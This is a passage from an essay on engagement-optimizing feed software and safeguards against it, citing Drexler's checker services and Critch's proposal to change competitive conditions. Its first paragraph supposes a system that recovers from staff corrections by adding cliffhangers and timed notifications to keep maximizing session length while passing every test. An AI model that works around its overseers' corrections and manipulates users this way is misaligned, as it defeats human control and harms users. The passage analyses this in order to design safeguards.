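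Faster recovery could also become a problem, because the system could recover from corrections by staff as it does from other disturbances. Suppose staff switch off autoplay to shorten late-night sessions but continue to reward the software for session length. The software might make up the loss with cliffhangers, then with better-timed notifications, and each change would pass its test. Removing features one at a time would achieve little. Staff would have to stop rewarding longer late-night sessions or set a limit that no gain could override.

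Drexler's work suggests another safeguard, having separate services check each other. A company could reward one system for finding harm to users, keep the launch metric out of its score, and let it block a launch. This system would also rely on a measurement, so it could miss a change in users' preferences, as the launch test does, unless the company collected evidence of what users wanted before and after.

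A company that did all this might lose users to one that didn't. For such cases, Critch proposes changing the conditions of competition as well as the individual systems. For feeds, that could mean requiring every large platform to measure preference shifts before it lets software launch changes, so that no platform gains an advantage by skipping the measurement.
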